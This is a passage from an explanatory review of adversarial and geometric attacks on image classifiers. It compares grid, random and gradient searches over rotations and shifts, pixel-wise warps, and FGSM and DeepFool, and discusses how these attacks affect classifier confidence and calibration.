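| One random try | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps did slightly less damage than a single random try, and on ImageNet the two were almost equal. The steps were long enough for the search to cross the whole permitted range, since each covered 1% of it.

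Engstrom and colleagues looked for the reason by plotting the loss of individual images against rotation angle and horizontal shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them low. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little guidance. The angles at which ImageNet networks misclassified a single image often lay in several separate bands, with correct labels in between.

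Suppose the loss for a picture is 0.2 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 6 degrees, 0.3 at 12 degrees and 2.4 at 20 degrees, and the classifier mislabels it only between 17 and 23 degrees. A gradient search that starts at 3 degrees climbs to the low peak near 6 and stays there, because the loss falls on both sides. The mislabeled range covers 6 of the 60 permitted degrees, so one random angle has a 10% chance of landing in it. The chance that at least one of ten random angles lands in it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

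For pixel attacks, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached very similar losses from many different starting points, so it rarely mattered which local maximum it found. The number of dimensions may explain the difference. A search over three settings can easily reach a point where every direction lowers the loss, but with thousands of pixel values, at least one direction is likely to raise it.

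Repeated random tries also fool the classifier on fewer images than the result of a single try would suggest. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 60.9% chance of surviving a random transformation, only 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%, would survive ten of them, but 20.1% did. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1%, but 47.8% survived. The classifier must therefore be much harder to fool on some images than on others. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by counting the transformations in the grid that caused each image to be misclassified. Most images had only a few, while a sizeable minority were misclassified at 20% of the grid points or more.

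### Does cropping explain the errors?

Rotations and shifts push part of the picture out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation in the range cut off any of it. They also trained new networks on pictures with the same black border.

| Worst-case change | CIFAR-10, ordinary frame | CIFAR-10, black canvas | ImageNet, ordinary frame | ImageNet, black canvas |
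|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 91.8% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Shift | 66.2% | 83.4% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Rotation | 24.7% | 12.4% | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| Rotation and shift | 2.8% | 6.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% |

Keeping the whole image in view didn't prevent the failures, and on ImageNet it made all three kinds of change more harmful. The only clear improvement was for shifts on CIFAR-10, where cropping may account for much of the original drop in accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the networks were trained differently.

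Black borders could confuse a network, so Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the empty areas of CIFAR-10 images with a mirror image of the picture. Under grid search, the network still failed on more than 90% of images with either filling, with an accuracy of 5.4% for mirrored filling and 8.1% for black. The 8.1% should match the 2.8% in the main results, which used the same network and range, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

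### Manitest and the length of a transformation

Grid search looks for any transformation within fixed limits that fools the network. The alternative is to look for the smallest change that does, as DeepFool does. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) took this approach to rotations, shifts and changes of scale two years before the work of Engstrom and colleagues.

Researchers first needed a way to tell which of two transformations is smaller. A rotation of 5 degrees and a shift of 2 pixels have different units, so their numbers can't be meaningfully compared. Pixel distance doesn't work well either. If a row of black pixels contains one white pixel with a value of 1, shifting the row by one pixel changes two values by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. Shifting it by five pixels gives the same distance. Once an object's old and new positions no longer overlap, moving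 it further doesn't increase the distance.

Fawzi and Frossard instead used geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route between two pictures through transformed versions of the image. It is like measuring the distance between two cities along the Earth's surface rather than through it. The white pixel has to pass through every position on its way, and each one-pixel move adds 1.41, so a five-pixel shift has a length of 7.07. The same measure applies to any mixture of rotation, shift and scaling, because it adds up how much the picture changes along the route. Dividing the length by the image's L2 norm makes scores comparable across pictures.

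Manitest searches a grid of possible transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotation and 0.1 for scale. It starts at the unchanged picture and works outwards in order of geodesic distance, checking the classifier's label at each point. The distance to the first point where the label changes gives the score for that picture. A higher average score means a more robust classifier.

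The table shows the error rates and average scores of four classifiers on MNIST. Two are support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier, one with flat decision boundaries and one with curved ones. The scattering classifier uses fixed filters designed to tolerate small shifts and deformations.

| Classifier | Error rate | Shifts | Rotation and scaling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
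| Linear SVM | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Curved SVM | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering classifier | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Scores are lowest in the last column because a search that allows more kinds of movement can find a smaller transformation that causes an error. Accuracy was also a poor guide to robustness. The convolutional network and the scattering classifier made almost the same number of errors on unchanged digits, but the scattering classifier withstood clearly larger shifts.

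On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard compared convolutional networks with one, two and three layers. Adding the third layer reduced the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but strongly increased the robustness score. Scores were much lower than on MNIST. A person could hardly see the difference between a picture with an average score and the version of it that fooled the three-layer network.

Manitest becomes slow as settings are added, because each one multiplies the number of grid points. Fawzi and Frossard reported no results for ImageNet.

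### ManiFool

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the outward search with gradient steps. Their method, ManiFool, resembles DeepFool, which two of them had designed earlier. DeepFool can change each pixel along the gradient, but ManiFool is limited to images that a rotation, shift or other permitted transformation could produce.

At each step, ManiFool computes the pixel changes that would move the image most quickly towards a different label, then finds the small transformation that comes closest to making them. Suppose the values of three neighbouring pixels increase in steps of 10, and only shifts are allowed. The gradient step would change them by +3, −1 and +1. No shift can do that, but moving the content by a tenth of a pixel raises all three by 1, the closest match. ManiFool moves the image in that direction, recomputes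 the gradient and continues until the label changes. It repeats the process for several wrong classes and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST digits, using the same small convolutional network for both. A lower score means the method found smaller transformations.

| Allowed changes | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time per image | Manitest time per image |
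|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shifts | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| All three | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool found transformations that were between 1% and 9% longer than Manitest's, but it ran roughly six to ten times as fast when there were three or more settings.

The method was fast enough for Kanbak and colleagues to test AlexNet and several VGG and ResNet networks on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. In one example, a barely visible transformation made AlexNet label a horse as a basset hound. Deeper networks were more robust within the VGG and ResNet families, but not always across them, since ResNet-18 was less robust than the shallower VGG-16. The ranking changed under random transformations, where ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks. A network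 that is robust to ordinary changes of viewpoint may therefore not be the hardest to attack.

Gradient search failed in Engstrom and colleagues' tests, which casts some doubt on these ImageNet scores. ManiFool has features meant to get it past low peaks, including momentum, which keeps part of the previous step's direction. It also came close to Manitest's result on MNIST. But the MNIST network was small, and Engstrom and colleagues found more low peaks on the other datasets. They considered it unclear, because of those peaks, how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search. If ManiFool misses shorter routes on ImageNet, the networks are less robust than their scores suggest, and the ranking could be wrong if it misses more on some networks than on others.

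### Warps chosen pixel by pixel

A rotation moves every pixel according to one rule. If the attacker can move each pixel separately, the attack has thousands of settings, so gradients become useful again.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave each pixel of the new image a horizontal and a vertical offset to the point in the original image where it gets its value. Together these offsets form a flow field, which has 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels. When a point falls between pixels, bilinear interpolation computes its value, as it does for a rotation.

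The attacker chooses a wrong class and adjusts the flow field to minimise

L_adv + τ · L_flow.

The first part is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the score of the chosen class, and it reaches its minimum when the chosen class scores highest. The second part penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently. The penalty is 0 if two neighbours both move one pixel to the right, and 2 if one moves a pixel right and the other a pixel left. Shifting the whole picture therefore adds no penalty, while tearing it apart adds a large one. The constant τ, which was 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the balance between the two parts.

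On undefended networks, Xiao and colleagues reported that the attack had success rates of at least 99.95% for three MNIST networks and, on CIFAR-10, 99.6% for a ResNet-32 and 98.8% for a much larger wide ResNet. The flow fields moved pixels mostly along the edges of objects. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could spot the warps by showing 93 online workers pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one original and one warped, for two seconds. The workers chose the warped photograph as more realistic in 47% of 2,740 trials, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

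*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) adapts DeepFool to the same kind of warp. The method estimates how fast the gap between two class scores would close if each pixel moved slightly, takes the shortest step that should close it, and repeats until the label changes. Its warps also concentrate on edges, because moving a pixel has more effect where the picture changes quickly. Where values rise by 50 per pixel, a half-pixel shift changes the value by 25, while in uniform sky the same shift has no effect.

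Alaifari and colleagues measured a warp by the largest distance any pixel moved, and counted an attack as successful if that distance was no more than 3 pixels. The success rates cover only images the network originally labelled correctly, and the average movement covers only successful attacks.

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Success rate | Average largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
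| MNIST-A | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1.20 pixels |
| MNIST-B | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.08 pixels |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.6% | 98.9% | 0.60 pixels |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.0% | 99.8% | 0.56 pixels |

These rates correspond to an accuracy below 1% on the two ImageNet networks. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search rotated ImageNet pictures and shifted them by up to 24 pixels, but a ResNet-50 still reached 31.4% accuracy. The warps are about forty times smaller than those shifts but do more damage, because the attacker chooses two numbers for every pixel and has access to the gradients.

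Tiny warps can make large changes to pixel values. On Inception v3, the largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 52/255. This far exceeds the usual L∞ budgets, although the warped photographs looked the same as the originals.

These attacks fall between geometric transformations and adversarial perturbations. When neighbouring pixels can move independently, each one can take any value found nearby in the image, which is much like choosing pixel values one at a time. Alaifari and colleagues tested how much the attack relies on this freedom by smoothing the movements with increasingly wide filters, which force larger areas to move together.

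| Filter width (standard deviation) | Success rate on Inception v3 | Average largest movement |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 99.1% | 0.53 pixels |
| 1 pixel | 98.9% | 0.60 pixels |
| 2 pixels | 95.9% | 0.77 pixels |
| 4 pixels | 86.7% | 0.96 pixels |
| 8 pixels | 67.5% | 1.17 pixels |

Smooth warps needed larger movements and failed more often, so these attacks work partly by moving neighbouring pixels differently. Even the smoothest warps fooled the network on two-thirds of the images. The 3-pixel limit may be too strict for smooth warps, since they can move content further before a viewer notices.

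Both attacks need the network's gradients. *STBA* (2024) applies a similar flow field in a black-box setting, where it estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It warps only the high-frequency part of the picture, which contains the fine detail.

### A wider set of physical changes

Random tries work for many other changes with only a few settings. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang applied the worst-of-*k* search to 24 transformations, with 50 tries per image. Eight were geometric: shift, rotation, scaling, shear, affine, piecewise affine (which bends the picture in sections), perspective and elastic. The others were types of noise, blur, lighting and weather.

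A ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation labelled 68.4% of unchanged ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy averaged 21.4% over the 24 attacks.

| Group | Number of transformations | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6 | 14.6% |
| Weather | 3 | 15.7% |
| Geometric | 8 | 21.0% |
| Blur | 5 | 28.8% |
| Lighting | 2 | 33.7% |

The paper's text assigns the group figures in the table to a smaller ten-class version of ImageNet and gives another set for ImageNet itself, but the labels are probably swapped. Weighted by the number of transformations in each group, the table's figures average 21.4%, which matches the overall ImageNet result. The other set averages 33.8%, close to the 33.2% reported for the ten-class version.

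The geometric attacks reduced accuracy by 47 points on average, and affine and perspective changes were generally the most harmful of them. The groups' ranking depends on the range that Sehwag and colleagues allowed for each transformation, so it doesn't show that noise is inherently more harmful than geometric transformations. Some of the noise was also conspicuous, such as coarse noise, which covers whole blocks of the picture and reduced accuracy to as little as 0.1%.

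Sehwag and colleagues also tried gradient search, with very limited success. They plotted the loss against the strength of a perspective change, impulse noise, contrast or cloud, and found the same uneven surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotations and shifts. The difficulty with gradient search therefore extends beyond geometric changes.

### Worst-case tests on newer networks

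All of the networks above are old, and a full repeat of the rotation-and-shift search on classifiers from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. Jiao and colleagues' 2026 tests of rotated photographs report only average accuracy.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) ran the closest recent test, in *Alias-Free ViT*, but it covers only shifts. They trained two sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet and searched a grid of shifts for one that changed the predicted label. The shifts were cyclic, meaning they wrap around the frame, so no content was lost. With whole-pixel shifts, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger network and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller one.

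Random shifts changed the larger network's label for 8.6% of the pictures and the smaller one's for 16.3%. Michaeli and Soudry built versions of both networks that avoid the subsampling errors described in the previous section. The same search lowered the larger version's accuracy only from 81.8% to 81.3%, and the smaller version's from 70.5% to 69.9%. Much of the damage from the worst shift therefore came from the networks' design rather than the pictures, at least for cyclic shifts.

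## What does each kind of change do to the classifier's confidence?

An attack can lower a classifier's accuracy without lowering its confidence. FGSM often produces wrong labels with an average confidence above 95%, while DeepFool stops where the old and new labels have almost equal probability. Rotating handwritten digits tends to lower confidence in the predicted class, but it lowers accuracy much more.

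### High-confidence errors under FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated FGSM with a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an attack with ε = 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That ε corresponds to a change of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Confidence in the top prediction rose by about 42 points, while confidence in "panda" fell to at most 0.7%.

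Tests on whole datasets gave similar results. In the table, ε is 0.25 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, where it applies to preprocessed pixel values.

| Classifier | Dataset | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random changes of exactly ±ε | MNIST | 86.2% | 97.3% |
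| Maxout, trained with random changes of up to ±ε | MNIST | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Larger maxout, trained on FGSM images | MNIST | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

The linear classifier made more errors than the ordinary maxout network but with less confidence, so the error rate does not reliably indicate confidence. Adversarial training cut the error rate by about four-fifths, but the remaining errors had an average confidence of 81.4%.

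The 17.9% error rate also understates the worst case. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations on the ordinary maxout network and applied them to the adversarially trained one, the error rate was 19.6%. A thorough search on the adversarially trained network would have found perturbations at least that harmful.

A two-class example shows why FGSM can produce such high confidence. Suppose the correct class starts with a score 2 higher than the other class, and each increase of 1 in ε reduces that lead by 1.

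| ε | Lead of the correct class | Predicted label | Confidence in the predicted class | Confidence in the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | correct | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | correct | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | −2 | wrong | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | −6 | wrong | 99.8% | 0.2% |

As an adversarial perturbation grows, confidence in the true class falls steadily, but confidence in the predicted class falls to 50% and then rises again. FGSM always uses its full perturbation budget, so it can push an image far past the 50% point. Deep networks have curved loss surfaces, so their confidence may not follow this pattern exactly.

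A more recent thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), also reports that adversarial perturbations drastically reduced accuracy while softmax probabilities remained high. It assesses calibration with histograms of confidence for correct and incorrect predictions, but gives no numerical calibration error.

Very high confidence in the correct class can also make FGSM and PGD fail. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) tested a network called RS-NN, which assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 59.97% at every budget from 0.02 to 0.05, while an ordinary network's accuracy was 0.04% or less. The thesis explains that RS-NN's correct predictions were so confident that the gradient was zero. The same problem led Croce and Hein to replace PGD's usual loss. The constant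 accuracy may therefore be due more to the attack failing than to the network being robust.

### The near tie after DeepFool

In the two-class example, DeepFool would stop just past the point where the two classes tie. Its 2% overshoot would change the correct class's lead from 2 to −0.04, giving the wrong class a confidence of 51%.

With three classes and final scores of 5, 5 and 0, the exponentials are 148.4, 148.4 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 297.8, gives probabilities of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. A slight increase in either of the first two scores makes that class the predicted label but barely changes its probability.

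If all three scores were 5, each class would have a probability of only 0.333. Confidence at the boundary can therefore be well below 50% when more than two classes have substantial probabilities. It is never much above 50%, because the top two probabilities are almost equal.

In an ImageNet example from *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023), DeepFool changed a photograph's label from "goose" to "albatross". The classifier then assigned a probability of 48.57% to "albatross" and 48.51% to "goose".

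### Four attacks on five networks

The near tie also appears in averages over many images. In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) on five networks. Their "mean confidence" is the average probability of the true class, so it doesn't show how much probability the wrong label received.

The table gives their MNIST results. The second column shows accuracy, then true-class confidence, before the attack. The other columns show how many percentage points each measure lost.

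| Network | Before attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92%, 91% | 68, 67 | 33, 32 | 91, 53 | 11, 5 |
| LeNet | 91%, 92% | 11, 13 | 1, 3 | 93, 52 | 6, 3 |
| Simple convolutional | 96%, 96% | 84, 81 | 86, 84 | 72, 50 | 86, 60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96%, 92% | 8, 9 | 3, 3 | 96, 54 | 17, 10 |
| VGG11 | 96%, 97% | 4, 5 | 15, 16 | 93, 49 | 2, 1 |

Under FGSM and PGD, accuracy and true-class confidence fell by nearly equal amounts. This would happen if most images either were still classified correctly with high confidence or moved so far past the decision boundary that the true class had almost no probability.

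DeepFool lowered accuracy by 72 to 96 points but confidence in the true class by only 49 to 54 points. The true class still had an average probability of 38% to 48%, close to what a near tie between two classes would give. C&W similarly lowered the simple convolutional network's accuracy by 86 points and its confidence by 60. Zarras et al. had set C&W to leave only a small margin past the decision boundary.

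On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, DeepFool lowered accuracy by 54 to 83 points and true-class confidence by 35 to 46 points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 11 to 44 points and true-class confidence by 3 to 22 points. The CIFAR-10 networks had less accuracy and confidence to lose because their accuracy was only 18% to 61% before the attack.

Some of the figures can't be right. LeNet's accuracy on MNIST appears to fall by 93 points from 91%. The paper also gives LeNet an initial misclassification rate of 6%, so it probably started at about 94% accuracy. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, the column for the change in confidence repeats the rise in misclassification for every network, which is probably a misprint.

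The results also don't rank the attacks reliably. PGD did less damage than FGSM to three of the five MNIST networks, which suggests that its settings were poor or that the two attacks had different perturbation budgets. Zarras et al. acknowledge that they didn't tune the attacks for each network. DeepFool should keep changing an image until the predicted label changes, but it left the simple convolutional network with about 24% accuracy. Zarras et al. used the ART library's version of DeepFool, which also failed on more than a fifth of the images in one of Cinà and colleagues' tests.

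In PeerJ's published *Review History*, one reviewer of the original submission wrote that the lack of public code limited replication, and another later described the models, datasets and attacks as very common.

### Adding a confidence requirement to DeepFool

An attacker can avoid the near tie by continuing past the boundary. Labib and colleagues designed Enhanced Targeted DeepFool to do this. The attacker chooses a wrong class and a minimum confidence, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

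1. Compute the scores and gradients of the original class and the target class.
2. Divide the absolute difference between the two scores by the squared length of the gradient difference.
3. Multiply the gradient difference by that number and add the result to the image.
4. Stop if the target class is now the predicted label and its softmax probability has reached the minimum. Otherwise, start again from the new image.

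The absolute value in step 2 keeps the image moving forward after it crosses the boundary. If the scores are linear, each further step doubles the target's lead, so a lead of 0.04 reaches 2.56 after six steps. With two classes, this raises the target's confidence from 51% to 93%.

Labib and colleagues measured perturbation size on four datasets as the L2 distance from the original image, given as a percentage of the largest possible distance. The number in brackets is the average confidence in the target class.

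| Minimum confidence | ImageNet | Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44% (0.35) | 0.008% (0.53) | 0.026% (0.53) | 0.042% (0.65) |
| 0.50 | 1.55% (0.66) | 0.008% (0.57) | 0.029% (0.60) | 0.043% (0.72) |
| 0.70 | 1.73% (0.81) | 0.009% (0.80) | 0.033% (0.79) | 0.046% (0.85) |
| 0.90 | 2.03% (0.94) | 0.010% (0.95) | 0.039% (0.93) | 0.052% (0.96) |

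Requiring at least 90% confidence made the perturbations 41% larger on ImageNet, 50% larger on the satellite images and about 25% larger on the other two datasets. The attack still succeeded on at least 97% of images. On ImageNet, the average number of steps rose from 23 to 29.

With no minimum confidence required, the average confidence on ImageNet was 0.35. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since many of the thousand classes can share the probability. The average of 0.65 on traffic signs is too high for a near tie, where neither class can be much above 0.5, so the last step must often have landed well past the boundary.

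The target classes in these attacks were chosen at random, and such classes are usually further away than the nearest wrong class. The extra distance needed for high confidence could therefore be a larger fraction of the total when any wrong label will do. In the goose example, the enhanced method made the network label the bird "mongoose" with 95.10% confidence, and the change grew from 0.23% to 1.57%. Part of that increase came from reaching "mongoose" instead of "albatross", so it overstates the extra change needed for confidence alone.

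The size of the perturbation needed also depends on the network. With a minimum confidence of 95%, the average perturbation on ImageNet was 2.14% for ResNet-50 and 11.27% for a vision transformer. The attack succeeded on 97% of images for ResNet-50 and 89% for the transformer.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence should fall when rotation makes it less accurate. If a network labels only 60% of rotated digits correctly, its average confidence on them should be about 60%. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy.

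The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into buckets by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and average the gaps, giving fuller buckets more weight. With N images and Bₛ for the images in bucket s,

ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ|/N) × |accuracy(Bₛ) − confidence(Bₛ)|.

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

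Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a useless classifier can have a perfect ECE. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish one image from another.

They therefore also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and an ideal answer of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. For the cat picture in the first section, with probabilities of 0.13 for "cat", 0.87 for "car" and 0.00 for "frog", the score is (0.87² + 0.87² + 0²)/3, or about 0.50.

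### Confidence on rotated digits

Rotating an image can lower a classifier's confidence and then raise it again under a wrong label. In *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020), a slight rotation of a handwritten 1 reduced the network's softmax confidence from 99% to 74%. At 90 degrees, the network labelled the digit "7" with 99% confidence. This resembles the two-class FGSM example, where confidence in the predicted class falls until the two classes tie, then rises again as the prediction switches to the other class. The paper's proposed uncertainty method instead placed the digit between "7" and "4", with high uncertainty.

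Averaged over many digits, confidence falls, but by much less than accuracy. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) tested networks trained on upright digits, including some with activation functions intended to improve their uncertainty estimates. Even in these, average confidence in the predicted class never fell below about 0.55, while accuracy fell below 0.2. Networks with ordinary piecewise linear units had similar accuracy but were more overconfident.

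In the same tests, accuracy rose again near 180 degrees, probably because an upside-down 0, 1 or 8 looks much like an upright one. But the average loss of the networks with better uncertainty estimates hardly improved. The paper suggests this is because a network can confidently mistake an upside-down 6 for a 9, or an upside-down 9 for a 6.

A classifier's probabilities can also give a set of labels instead of only the top one. A 95% prediction set contains the most probable labels, added in order until their probabilities total at least 95%. If the probabilities are reliable, the set should contain the correct label for about 95% of images.

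*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) applied this test to predictions from Ovadia and colleagues' networks. When digits were rotated by 15 degrees, all seven methods produced sets that contained the correct label at least 95% of the time. This proportion fell as the angle increased, then rose again after about 120 degrees. Small rotations therefore don't necessarily make a network's uncertainty unreliable, at least on MNIST.

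### Corrections that fail under larger changes

Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce overconfidence without changing the predicted label. It divides every score by the same number, the temperature, which researchers choose using images held back from training. If two classes score 5 and 3, the classifier's confidence in the top class is 88%. A temperature of 2 changes the scores to 2.5 and 1.5 and lowers that confidence to 73%.

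A temperature chosen on upright digits suits the errors the network makes on them, but the same correction may be far too small when rotation causes many more errors. Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods on increasingly rotated or shifted digits and found that every other method except the ordinary, uncorrected network had better Brier scores than temperature scaling.

Stochastic variational inference (SVI) had the best Brier score and lower confidence overall on these digits under large rotations and shifts, though it had the lowest accuracy on unchanged digits. SVI learns a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single value, then averages the predictions from many sampled sets of weights. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports a related method whose uncertainty rose much more on rotated digits than that of the other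 models in its comparison.

The methods ranked differently on photographs. Ovadia and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on 16 kinds of change at five strengths, using Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the changes grew stronger. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. SVI was difficult to use on ImageNet. Their summary combines all 16 kinds, so it can't show how confidence responds to warping alone. Separate results for perspective, lens or grid distortion are scarce.

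Temperature scaling can still fail on recent models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under increasingly strong shifts in the data and found that neither temperature scaling nor an ensemble was better for every model. For DOFA-Base, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 0.017 under the weakest shift but raised it by 0.058 under the strongest, apparently relative to a single uncorrected network. An ensemble lowered it by 0.007 under the strongest shift. For Prithvi-v2-300 under the strongest shift, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 0.057 and an ensemble raised it by 0.027. These results are about data shifts in general, so they are only indirect evidence about rotation.

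### What a confidence threshold would catch

A simple safeguard is to reject any prediction with confidence below a threshold, such as 0.9, and have a person check the image.

Rejecting predictions with a confidence below 0.9 would catch few of the FGSM errors made by Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary maxout network. If a fraction p of the wrong predictions had a confidence below 0.9 and the rest had a confidence of at most 1, the average would be below 0.9p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.1p. The actual average was 0.976, so p must be less than 0.24. The threshold would therefore miss more than 76% of the errors, or about 68% of all the attacked digits.

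Their adversarially trained network had an average confidence of 81.4%, which allows a much wider range of results. The threshold could catch between about 11% and all of the errors, depending on how the individual confidences were distributed.

Even a confidence threshold of 0.6 would reject almost every image that the original DeepFool alters to a near tie between two classes. It would also reject some unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. For example, it would reject the original panda image, which has a confidence of 57.7%, but accept the altered version as a gibbon.

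An attacker who knows the confidence threshold can use Enhanced Targeted DeepFool to exceed it. On ImageNet, reaching a minimum confidence of 0.9 made the average perturbation 41% larger, so the threshold forces the attacker to change the image more but doesn't prevent the attack.

For rotated digits, the threshold would catch only some errors. It would reject the slightly tilted 1 with 74% confidence but accept the 1 that the network labelled "7" with 99%. In the 2021 tests, average confidence over ten classes was 0.55 at the worst angles, so at least 44% of predictions there must have fallen below 0.9. The rest could still include many errors, because accuracy at those angles was below 20%.

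Some methods make a confidence threshold more useful than others. When Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy only on predictions above a given confidence, SVI was the most accurate method on the altered MNIST digits.

A confidence threshold that works for random rotations may protect much less against an attacker who can choose the angle. The attacker needs only one permitted angle at which the network gives a wrong label with confidence above 0.9. Searching for the angle with the highest loss would tend to find such angles, because the loss is high when the network assigns very little probability to the true class.

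## Which change causes the largest drop in accuracy?

DeepFool causes the largest drop in accuracy almost by definition, because it keeps changing each image until the label flips. Among attacks with a fixed budget, PGD and an exhaustive search over rotations and shifts each cut accuracy on two nearly identical CIFAR-10 networks from about 93% to below 3%. FGSM and the worst rotation without a shift each left about a quarter of the images correctly labelled, while a random rotation left three-quarters. On ImageNet, the strongest pixel attacks did more damage than the worst rotations and shifts. These results depend on the budgets, which the experimenters set separately for pixel changes and for rotations and shifts.

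### Why a single ranking misleads

How far DeepFool lowers accuracy is a poor indication of how hard a classifier is to fool. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023) describes the attack as guaranteeing success against classifiers of aerial photographs. If DeepFool needs a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 to fool one network and 1.0 to fool another, it reduces both to near-zero accuracy even though the second is much harder to fool. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) found that DeepFool and FGSM fooled classifiers at similar rates, but that DeepFool did so with smaller perturbations.

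The drop in accuracy from FGSM depends on ε, and a large enough ε defeats any classifier. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used ε = 100, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale, and accuracy was between 0% and 0.6% for all five networks and both ensembles it tested. An ε of 100 lets an attacker compress a picture's full brightness range into values from 100 to 155. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

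The drop in accuracy from rotation depends on the range of angles and on whether the angle is random or the worst one found by a search. With rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, a CIFAR-10 network lost 17 percentage points of accuracy when the angle was random and 68 when it was the worst of 31 tested.

Which network is more robust can depend on the attack. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets trained on a medium amount of data. The ResNets were more robust to FGSM, and the transformers to PGD.

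In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare models only when the task, norm, budget and attack settings are the same. They make no claims about how results under the L2 norm compare with results under the L∞ norm. Both norms at least measure changes to pixel values, whereas a rotation budget is in degrees. Comparing adversarial perturbations with geometric transformations therefore requires a common scale. The four obvious candidates are pixel distance, visibility to people, the attacker's knowledge and the number of queries.

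### Pixel distance

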